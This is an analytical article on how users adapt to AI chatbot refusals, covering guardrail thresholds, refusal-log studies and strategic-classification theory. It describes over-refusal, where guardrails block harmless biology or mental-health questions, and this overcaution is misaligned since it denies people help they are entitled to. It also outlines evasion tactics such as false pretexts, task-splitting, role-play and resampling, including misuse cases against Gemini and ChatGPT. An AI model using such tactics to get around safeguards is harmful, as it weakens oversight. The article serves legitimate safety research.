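# How users adapt to AI refusals, and what refusals teach them about a guardrail's threshold

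## What does a guardrail decide, and what can a refused user change?

An AI guardrail is a system, either inside an AI model or separate from it, that decides whether the model may answer a request. Companies use guardrails to stop their chatbots from helping people build weapons, commit fraud or break into computers. When a guardrail refuses a request, some users give up, while others change the request and send it again. Some users expect a refusal and change the request before they first send it. Changing a request so that the guardrail approves it is called strategic adaptation. How well it works depends on the guardrail's threshold for refusing and on how much users can learn about that threshold from a refusal.

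### An estimate plus a rule

A guardrail has two parts. A harm estimator takes a request $x$ and estimates the probability $p(x)$ that answering it will lead to harm. A rule then compares $p(x)$ with a decision threshold $t$. The guardrail refuses if $p(x) \geq t$, and otherwise the model answers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when they mix. The estimator scores the request at 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, so the guardrail refuses. Any change that lowers the score by more than 0.10 will get the request through, but the user knows neither the score nor the threshold.

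If the estimator is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 requests that score 0.30 lead to harm and 70 don't. The guardrail refuses all 100. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many harmless requests the operator will turn away to stop one harmful one. For requests that score right at 0.20, that number is four.

The estimate and the rule often come from different parties. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free harm classifier that returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. In a sample output from OpenAI's guardrail documentation, one message gets 0.95 for hate and 0.12 for violence. The developer who called the classifier decides what happens next. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* suggests filtering the content, sending it to a reviewer or acting against the account. Two apps could run the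 same classifier, and one could answer the cleaning question while the other refused it.

This picture is simpler than some real systems. Many models refuse because they were trained to, with no separate number behind the refusal that anyone could read off. In that case $p(x)$ and $t$ only describe how the model behaves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, receive the same marker for a block by a separate classifier and a refusal by the model itself. A category, where there is one, shows which classifier fired.

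The input $x$ includes more than the sentence the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the automated checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so a guardrail can refuse a user because of a document they never read.

### A probability, or an upper bound on one

The 0.30 in the cleaning case could come from either of two calculations, and the choice between them affects how many people the guardrail refuses.

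An estimator rarely has one settled theory of how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, picture a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee could average its members' estimates to get a probability of harm, but that probability will be wrong if the member who is right is in the minority. Or it could use the highest estimate as an upper bound, since the true probability of harm cannot be higher than that.

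Real theories differ in credibility, so Bengio and colleagues let only the plausible ones set the bound. Write $P(\tau \mid D)$ for the probability of a theory $\tau$ given the data $D$. The two estimates are

$$p_{\text{avg}}(x) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau), \qquad p_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_{\tau \in I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

The theories are ranked from most to least probable, and the set $I^{\alpha}$ contains each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. A small $\alpha$ lets in unlikely theories, but if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability, the bound holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

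For example, three theories about the cleaning question might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and put the chance of harm at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 respectively. The weighted average is 0.09, which is under the threshold of 0.20, so a guardrail that used the average would let the user get an answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, all three theories count, so the bound is 0.30 and the guardrail refuses. If $\alpha$ is raised to 0.2, the least likely theory no longer counts, the bound falls to 0.10, and the user gets an answer.

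Once the set includes every theory, a cautious bound refuses everything the average would refuse at the same threshold, and some other requests too, because the largest of several numbers is never below their average. The extra refusals can fall mostly on harmless requests. If 0.09 was the right probability of harm for the cleaning question, 91 of every 100 such requests would have done no damage.

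Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions to collect rewards, for up to 25 picks. A reward above a certain level blows up the machine and ends the run. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to 0 rejected almost every action, even at lenient thresholds, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes a bit safer and sometimes a bit less safe. The simulation is a toy, but it doesn't suggest that a bound improves safety without reducing reward, and the first open problem they list is how to limit overcaution.

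Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build a predictor that could serve as such a guardrail. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports its government funding. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, which judges an answer by how much it adds to the likelihood of harm instead of by the total likelihood. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm, with the answer released and with it withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

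That can change the verdict on the cleaning question. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.30 if the chatbot answers. If the chance would be 0.10 without an answer, answering raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.35. If it would be 0.25 anyway, because the warning is printed on every bottle, answering raises them by only about 0.25.

Some of the caution has also moved from the estimate to the threshold. In the 2026 design, the threshold is conservative to allow for errors in the estimate. *SAGE*, another guardrail design from 2026, keeps the caution in the estimate by computing the highest expected loss over a set of plausible probabilities. A refused user can't see this difference, because a high estimate and a low threshold produce the same refusal.

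These proposals help less with users who adapt. Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse by humans outside the scope of their 2026 safety argument. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* expects the familiar tricks for talking a model out of its rules to lose their effect on a predictor that never learned to follow instructions, though it adds that this needs more study. That seems plausible for tricks that work as commands, but a false statement of purpose could still mislead the predictor, which has to estimate harm from what the user wrote.

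### What a refused user sees

A block can look like any of these from the user's side:

- Nothing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was to weaken its answers to certain requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported. After a day of protest the company promised Fortune that users would see every such switch.
- A plain refusal, with no explanation.
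- A category. Claude's programming interface can return a label for cybersecurity, for biology or for attempts to extract the model's reasoning.
- A reason in words, from a line about company policy to a moral objection.
- A score. OpenAI's classifier gives its numbers to developers, who may or may not pass them on. Even then the threshold can stay hidden: a commenter in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* asks OpenAI to publish it, because developers are left guessing at the cutoff.
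- A partial answer. If a Claude classifier fires halfway through a reply, the text that has already arrived stays. *SAGE* makes a limited, safe answer one of its regular options.
- An answer from a weaker model, which Anthropic's apps now announce with a notice and a label.

A plain refusal is yes-or-no feedback because the user learns only the verdict. A category, a reason, a score or a partial answer is graded feedback. With a silent block, the user isn't told even the verdict.

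Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 responses. The models declined in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. In the other 2%, a filter returned only an error. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none and 6% cited the model's own rules. More than half offered help with something else. All the requests were harmful by design, so the figures don't show what people see when a guardrail refuses them by mistake. A user who receives a moral objection learns what was wrong with the request, but little about how close it was to the guardrail's threshold.

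### Three people with the same score

Three people might send the cleaning question in identical words. One wants to store the bottles safely, one wants to see what the chatbot will refuse, and one wants to hurt somebody. If the estimator has only the wording, it gives all three messages a score of 0.30. Some estimators have a little more information, since Anthropic also considers "trust signals" from the user's account.

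A guardrail can refuse many people by mistake when its operator wants a wide margin. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average across all topics. In August 2026 the company retrained the biology classifier, which in its own tests cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. But with a new classifier, it accepted more false alarms on routine coding and debugging.

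Better engineering will not always remove these mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often that happens in practice.

The curious user is harder to classify, because the same question can both probe the limits and be refused by mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after it came out and was switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

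Anthropic warns that sophisticated users who intend harm know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. They benefit from the same ambiguity that leads guardrails to refuse real researchers.

### What the user can change

Bricken and colleagues warn developers that resending a blocked request to Claude just triggers the block again. A refused user has to change something, and can do so in three general ways: rephrasing the request, splitting it into several smaller ones, or disguising it with a false purpose or setting.

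Rephrasing a refused request is ordinary, and Anthropic tells users that editing the message before retrying often helps. Organisations with legitimate security or biology work can also keep the request as it is and apply to the company for verified access, which loosens the safeguards for them.

Splitting works because the guardrail applies its threshold to one request at a time. In the simulation with the exploding machine, many runs at a threshold of 0.1 ended in an explosion even when the guardrail had access to the true probabilities. If each of 25 picks carries a 0.1 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.93. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that many answers, each acceptable alone, could add up to a larger risk.

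Whether an adaptation matters depends on how it affects the real harm. Gaming is a change that lowers the estimated harm but leaves the real harm as it was, like braking for a speed camera and accelerating once past it. Improvement lowers both, like slowing down for the whole road.

Suppose the cleaning question's score of 0.30 is also its true probability of harm. A user who lowers the score to 0.15 by inventing a purpose is gaming the guardrail, because the answer is as dangerous as before. A user who instead asks what to do after breathing in fumes may also score 0.15, but this is improvement, because the answer no longer needs to name a mixture. Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects can change what the classifier measures, and it can be used to work out when a user will choose gaming or improvement.

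Gaming in this sense isn't always wrongdoing. Suppose the true probability of harm was 0.02 and the estimator put it too high. A user who rewords the question until it scores 0.15 is gaming by this definition, because the real harm hasn't changed, but the new estimate is closer to the truth. The operator's records look much the same for this user and the one who invented a purpose, since both show a refusal, a milder version of the request, and an answer.

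## What do people do after an AI refuses them?

Most people stop, at least in that conversation. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used chat logs from two public websites to study what people did after 15 chatbot models refused them. In the main part of the study, the models refused about 22,000 opening requests. About one user in seven sent another message in the same conversation, and most of those users asked for the same thing again.

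Kireyev's estimates imply that only about one in five of the users who left after a refusal would have sent another message if the model had answered. People who send risky requests often leave after a single reply, whether or not the model refuses, so simply comparing users who were refused with users who got an answer can badly exaggerate the effect of a refusal. Users of Koala-13b, a chatbot from 2023, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev compared similar requests.

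### Refusals that come down to chance

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. This creates a natural experiment, because chance determines who is refused, as it determines who gets the treatment in a randomized trial. Suppose many people send the cleaning question in identical words, and the model refuses some and answers others. If the people it refused leave more often, the refusal is probably the reason.

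One of the logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site where visitors chose a model from a list. The other, WildChat, contains conversations from 2023 to mid-2025 on a site that offered OpenAI's models for free. Kireyev started with 354,127 English conversations and analysed those whose opening message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's harm classifier. This low threshold lets in many requests that are probably harmless.

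Write $T = 1$ if the model refused the opening request and $T = 0$ if it answered. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and let $Y(0)$ be the same for an answer. The effect Kireyev wanted is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,],$$

the average change in follow-up messages among the people the model really did refuse. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one conversation, so the study has to predict the missing one.

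GPT-4 Turbo received the same fan fiction request, word for word, in ten conversations. It refused nine times and wrote the story once. For one of the refused users, a statistical model estimated a 29% chance of a second message if GPT-4 Turbo had written the story. That user left, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 29 percentage points. The user who got the story had a predicted chance of 37% and also left. This suggests the predictions were too high, and the method corrects for it. The final estimate combines these shortfalls and corrections across the whole group of conversations.

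Most requests have no exact match, so the method also compares requests that are close in meaning and in risk score. Anything that affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next can bias this comparison if neither measure captures it. An example is a phrase that marks the writer as someone testing the model. Kireyev calculated that in six of the 13 groups of conversations with precise estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

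The method also needs a model whose refusals are partly random, which makes the strictest guardrails the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests it received, and its refusals were so predictable that little random variation remained.

### How many users a refusal drives away

Kireyev analysed each model separately on each sample of conversations, which gave 19 groups. In seven of the 13 groups with precise estimates, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, where the figures imply a fall from about 34% to about 17%. The drops for the November 2023 and January 2024 versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points.

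In the other six groups, Kireyev found no effect distinguishable from zero. One group used Llama-13b, the only model in the study trained only to predict text. Another used GPT-4.1 mini and had an estimated loss of 0.2 points. The figures imply that only about 2% of GPT-4.1 mini's users would have sent a second message even after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that share, whether or not users minded them. The same is true of GPT-4o mini on ordinary traffic, where the share was about 3%.

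The reaction also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal on ordinary traffic but 2.9 points on a sample that Kireyev selected for risky requests.

A language model labeled which replies were refusals, and Kireyev repeated the analysis with a second classifier's labels. The losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4o remained, but the loss for Vicuna-13b, another early chatbot, shrank from 7.1 points to 1.8 and could have been chance.

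A bigger problem is that leaving a conversation isn't the same as giving up. Someone who pastes the request into a new window, or into another company's chatbot, counts as having left. This clearly happened in WildChat, where about 80% of the closely matched pairs of requests in the three largest groups came from a single internet address. In one pair, the same user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice within a month, dropped the conversation where it refused and continued the one where it answered. So "most of them stop" is accurate about conversations, but it's probably too strong a claim about people.

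### What the persistent users send next

Kireyev used a language model to categorize the next message from every refused user who continued the conversation, and from a sample of about 2,000 users who had received an answer. The table leaves out empty messages. Its last column covers GPT-3.5 Turbo on WildChat, the only group where refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue.

| The next message | After an answer | After a refusal | After a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
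|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 82.8% | 58.3% | 60.8% |
| Uses role-play, manipulation or threats | 6.5% | 19.5% | 17.3% |
| Starts a new topic | 7.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Complains | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Gives thanks or makes small talk | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Other | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

After a refusal, 78% of these messages pursued the same request. The figure was higher after an answer, at 89%, because people normally follow up an answer by refining their request. But after a refusal, people used evasive tactics three times as often and complained eight times as often as they did after an answer.

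Out of every 100 refused conversations, then, about seven continued with a repeated or reworded request and about two with an evasive tactic.

The comparison doesn't show that refusals *cause* evasive tactics, because Kireyev drew the answered users at random from each group and didn't match them to refused users with similar requests. People whose requests get refused may already be more willing to try such tactics, and some may have used one from the start.

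The language model that did the sorting was given only the text, so it also couldn't distinguish a person who explains an innocent question better from one who rewords a dangerous question to sound milder.

### The users who didn't take no for an answer

For GPT-3.5 Turbo on WildChat, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with a refusal raising the chance of another message by 8.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 22.2, so the true effect could easily be zero. The interval is that wide because many conversations came from the same people, and repeated conversations with one user are much weaker evidence than the same number with different users. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, and the interval again included zero.

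After a refusal, 41% of these users' next messages were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in every other group. An empty message makes the chatbot write a new reply, and in the conversations Kireyev spot-checked, that reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. Of the messages that contained text, 78% retried or escalated the request, and 17.3% used evasive tactics, compared with 4.6% after an answer from the same model.

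The empty messages seem to account for all of the apparent gain. Kireyev's figures imply that about 33% of refused conversations in this group continued, compared with a predicted 25% if the model had answered. Without the empty messages, the share that continued drops to about 19%.

Sending an empty message isn't strategic adaptation under the definition used here, because the request stays the same. It works only where refusals are partly random. Bricken and colleagues describe a guardrail without that randomness when they warn that a blocked request to Claude will trigger the block again. A user who gets through by luck learns that asking again can work, but not which words triggered the refusal.

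It is unclear how much of this applies to the chatbots of late 2026. This version of GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from June 2023, and the newest model in the study, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. Kireyev warns that visitors to both websites were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, and that the numbers shouldn't be applied to consumer products. Testers may enjoy trying to get around a refusal, which would inflate the share of evasive tactics. The study also doesn't cover people who write in languages other than English. The safest conclusions are that these kinds of behaviour occur and that their mix depends heavily on the users.

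### Refusals that feel unfair

A log records what people did after a refusal but not what they thought of it, and their opinion probably affects whether they try again. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) looked at 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors send one request to two models and pick the better reply. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live prices. The classifier was right 88% of the time.

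Normal answers won 36% of their head-to-head comparisons, technical refusals 16%, and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with normal answers.

People predictably prefer an answer to a refusal, but they also respond better to technical refusals than to ethical ones, even though neither gives them an answer. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the machine but take an ethical refusal as a judgement on themselves. Another possible explanation is that technical refusals are compared with worse answers. If one model can't look up today's gold price, the other may only be guessing at it, and a refusal looks better next to a bad guess.

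Many of these users may have been right to object, since OpenAI's harm classifier didn't flag 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. Typical unflagged requests involved jokes or cheating in video games. The classifier may have missed some harmful requests, but voters did seem to notice the difference. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged requests, 11% on flagged ones, and 15% on flagged requests about illegal activity.

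Pasch excluded every Chatbot Arena conversation with more than one request, partly because follow-ups might include attempts to get around a refusal. The votes therefore measure users' annoyance but not what they did next. The voters also chose to take part and, unlike most users who are refused, could see a second model's reply.

A refusal can be worse than annoying for people who turn to a chatbot in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had been refused. Follow-up interviews included ten of the professionals and six of the users.

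One man told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for, and that he should see a doctor. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses for her, though she hadn't asked it to.

Both users wanted the AI to check what they meant before refusing. The man suggested that it could say what it thought he was asking and let him correct it. Some of the professionals described doing something similar with clients. One said that if a user asked where to find methamphetamine, a clinician would first ask what the person wanted from it. A landlord might have offered to waive the person's rent in exchange for the drug, in which case the real problem is the rent.

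A clarifying question invites the user to rephrase. It would help the guardrail when the first wording was misleading, by giving the estimator information it lacked. It would also help someone with a harmful purpose, who could lie. The man who wanted to be asked a clarifying question accepted that safeguards have to account for people who manipulate the model, but he thought most users were just trying to get help.

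Three people in the interviews reacted differently to being refused, though in a log like Kireyev's they would all look like users who left. One was angry at first but came to think the chatbot was right to send him to a professional. Another accepted that the refusal was meant as a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help. The woman who had asked about prayer moved to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which gave her some guidance, though in less depth than she wanted.

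Users have to notice a refusal before they can adapt to it. One woman said she preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject because then she knew that something she had said had set off the system.

The interviews covered six users, all volunteers, so they show that these reactions occur but not how common they are. They also suggest that a user who tries again after a refusal doesn't always have bad intentions.

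### Users who mean harm

AI companies ban accounts for misuse and publish some of the cases. They have better evidence of intent than public logs provide, because their investigators can follow an account over weeks and sometimes match it to activity elsewhere online. After a refusal, some users in these cases gave a false purpose, some made smaller requests, and some did without the model.

Google describes an attacker who asked Gemini to look for weaknesses in a compromised computer system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then disguised the request by claiming a harmless purpose, and Gemini helped. Google says the attacker appeared to learn from this and went on using the same pretext for several weeks. The refusal ruled out only one request, so the attacker seems to have learned more from the approval, which showed them a pretext they could reuse.

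OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who responded to refusals by splitting up the task. After ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software, the developer mostly asked for components that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the developer put them together elsewhere, but it couldn't observe that. It found no sign that the model had given the developer abilities beyond what public sources already offered.

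The third case is from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The status report broadly followed the structure of the original plan.

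ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but it apparently went ahead. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, most with almost no views. It is unknown whether another AI took over the planning, but the user's reports mentioned Chinese models running on the operation's own computers, where OpenAI can't refuse requests or ban accounts.

Malicious users often have a simpler reason than refusals for working with several AI models, as those in both OpenAI reports do, so the last case may not be typical. For example, a Russian propaganda network had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators, which suggests that it used different models for different tasks. Scam centres often change their behaviour and start again after a company shuts them down, but they are reacting to the loss of their accounts, which disrupts them more than a refusal does.

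The published cases don't show how often users are refused before they are banned. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, and it says that a meaningful share of the activity it sees falls into a grey zone of translating text, modifying code or building websites. Because these requests look like everyone else's, a guardrail that evaluates one request at a time is unlikely to refuse them, so many malicious users may never need to adapt.

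The cases also come from older or less guarded models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one of these operations involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Fable 5's strict guardrails might explain this, but the model had also been available for less than three months.

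Finally, these reports can only describe people who got caught. Anthropic based another analysis on 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little for investigators to find, as does someone who adapts so well that every request passes for legitimate work. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who are persistent enough to attract attention but not skilful enough to avoid it.

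## How does strategic classification model a refused user?

Strategic classification assumes that each user weighs the value of an answer against the effort of getting one, then does whatever benefits them most. This explains why some refused users give up and others try again. Researchers developed the theory around banks, schools and spam filters, but it also applies to guardrails.

### The guardrail moves first

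*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed, but this would stop working once parents found out and bought books that nobody would read.

Strategic classification models the interaction as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can change the input before Jury classifies it, but incurs a penalty for the change. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds. For a chatbot, the guardrail's operator is Jury and the users are Contestant.

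Let $f(x') = 1$ if the guardrail answers the request $x'$ and $f(x') = 0$ if it refuses. Let $c(x, x')$ be the manipulation cost, which is whatever the user gives up in effort, money, risk or usefulness by sending $x'$ in place of $x$. The user's best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\, f(x') - c(x, x') \,\big].$$

A user whose request already passes changes nothing. Any other user looks for the passing version that takes the least effort to produce, and sends it if that effort is less than 1, the value of an answer. If the effort is more than 1, the user gives up. Hardt and colleagues score a rejection as −1 instead of 0, so their users will put in effort up to 2, but the reasoning is the same.

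Jury does well when the verdict is right for the *original* input, so an operator gains nothing when a user makes a dangerous request look milder. But the two players can both benefit, as when a good student gets into a good college or a harmless user gets an answer. Hardt and colleagues therefore reject older models of spam filtering in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer had already studied a Stackelberg game between a classifier and an adversary in 2011. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) credits their paper and the one by Hardt and colleagues with starting the field. According to Hardt and colleagues, the 2011 paper concentrated on one type of linear classifier, measured the adversary's cost as a squared distance, and looked for the best classifier on the available sample of data. In their own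 game, the goal is to find the best classifier for the whole population from which the sample is drawn. Guardrails need the second kind of result because operators train them on old requests and use them on new ones.

### A threshold that allows for gaming

Suppose every user gains 1 from an answer and loses $5d$ by lowering a request's score by $d$. Lowering the score by 0.2 then cancels the gain, so nobody lowers it further. Suppose also that scores are accurate before anyone adapts, that every change is gaming, and that the operator wants to refuse requests whose true probability of harm is at least 0.5. That cutoff makes sense if refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one are equally bad. An operator who worried more about harm would choose a lower cutoff, but the argument would be the same.

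If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, users whose requests truly score between 0.5 and 0.7 change them to score just under 0.5 and get an answer. The operator can anticipate this and lower the threshold to 0.3. Then only requests that start below 0.5 can get under the threshold with a change that is worth the effort, so the guardrail answers exactly the requests it should.

| True probability of harm | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.3 |
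|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Gets an answer for free | Gets an answer for free |
| 0.4 | Gets an answer for free | Pays 0.5 for an answer |
| 0.6 | Pays 0.5 for an answer | Gives up |
| 0.8 | Gives up | Gives up |

The user at 0.4 is worse off so that the operator can be accurate. The operator always meant to answer this request, but the user now has to rework it first, and the rework doesn't make anyone safer. If requests are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, the average user in that range gives up half the value of the answer. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), which is mainly about random rules, gives a similar example in which fully qualified people have to make an extra effort only because others might cheat.

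The algorithm that Hardt and colleagues propose also works by shifting a threshold. It applies when each input takes a set amount of effort or money and a user who switches inputs spends only the difference, as when parents who own 50 books and want 100 buy only 50 more. The operator can then rank all inputs on one scale and only has to choose the cutoff. The algorithm chooses it by counting mistakes on labeled examples, after allowing for how far people will move.

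Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong and there was only a little gaming. But they estimated those costs with a rough model of the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message, so the test is better evidence of the algorithm's tolerance for errors than of how spammers behave.

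### The burden on honest users

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost to people like the user at 0.4 the social burden. It is the average price of approval for the people who deserve it. For a guardrail with threshold $t$, this is

$$B(t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, p(x') < t} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; \text{answering } x \text{ would do no harm}\Big].$$

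The burden includes people who would give up rather than do what approval requires. For example, three harmless users might send requests that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. (Four in ten requests that score 0.6 are harmless.) With the threshold at 0.5, their individual burdens would be 0, 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.17. With the threshold at 0.3, they would be 0, 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 0.67. Lowering the threshold restored the guardrail's accuracy but quadrupled the average burden.

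Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever people need more effort the further they raise their chance of a good outcome, and none to lower it. Under that condition, any threshold that makes the classifier more accurate than the naive one also increases the burden. Of the thresholds worth considering, Hardt and colleagues' solution has the highest accuracy and the heaviest burden. Milli and colleagues think most institutions should choose a threshold between that one and the naive one. They suggest tightening the rule gradually where people need time to work it out.

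The burden can also fall unequally on different groups. One group's honest members may get worse scores to begin with. For example, grammatical mistakes in a job application may be a sign of carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone who learned the language later. Or both groups may get the same scores, but one group may find it harder to change them. In both cases, a stricter threshold widens the gap between the groups.

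Milli and colleagues illustrate the first case with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so raising the score required for a loan increased the burden more for Black borrowers. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed that each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain.

Guardrails could plausibly produce both kinds of gap. A security researcher's honest questions look like an attacker's, so they score high from the start. Someone writing in a second language may get the same score as a native speaker but find rewording twice as hard. Their burden would always be double the native speaker's, so lowering the threshold in the three-user example would widen the gap from 0.17 to 0.67.

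### When a change makes the request safer

All of this assumes that users only game the guardrail. Suppose instead that the users who started between 0.5 and 0.7 got under the threshold by asking for something less dangerous. Their new requests actually have a probability of harm just below 0.5, so the operator should answer them. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would drive away people who had done what the guardrail was meant to encourage.

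Users choose whichever kind of change loses them less utility. Suppose a request scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. Inventing a purpose loses the user 5 units of utility per unit of score, or 0.5 in total. Asking for a less dangerous answer loses 8 per unit, or 0.8 in total, because the answer will be less useful. The user therefore games the guardrail by inventing a purpose. If the operator made the estimator give less weight to claims it can't check, so that gaming lost the user 12 per unit, or 1.2 in total, the same user would improve the request by asking for the safer answer, even with the threshold unchanged.

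*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can do this. In its main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or cheat on the test and copy the homework. The teacher sees the two marks but not how the students earned them.

Suppose an hour of studying adds one point to both a student's test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test, and an hour of copying adds three points to the homework. A student who spends half an hour on each shortcut gains 1.5 points on both marks, which beats studying under any sensible grading scheme. If the shortcuts add only 1.5 points an hour, the same split adds 0.75 points to each mark. Studying is then the best choice if the teacher weights the marks equally, but cheating is still better if only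 the test counts.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this reasoning holds in general. If people can move their effort from the desired actions to undesired ones and improve everything the evaluator sees, no rule will get them to choose the desired actions. Otherwise, a weighted sum of what the evaluator sees is enough. A guardrail that relies mostly on a request's stated purpose resembles the teacher who counts only the test.

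The students in this model want the highest grade possible, but a refused user only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to a refused user's situation, because its agents only try to pass the classifier with reasonably high probability.

An operator who wants to reward improvement also has to know which changes count as improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of an employer who favors programmers with many contributions to open-source software. This rule rewards improvement if contributing makes people better programmers. But if people contribute more because they are already good programmers, an applicant can add contributions without getting any better.

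Operators of guardrails face the same problem. Suppose past requests that mention a hospital job rarely led to harm, perhaps because most of the people who wrote them did work in hospitals. Once users learn that mentioning such a job helps get a request accepted, anyone can do it, and the mention stops being informative. Asking for less detail is different because it limits what anyone can do with the answer.

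Miller and colleagues prove that any method for reliably finding rules that reward improvement could also be used to find out which variables cause which. Past records generally can't settle that question, though experiments can. They stress that finding such rules isn't impossible, but that nobody should expect to succeed without thinking about causes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) note in *Causal Strategic Classification* that later papers make progress by assuming part of the causal structure.

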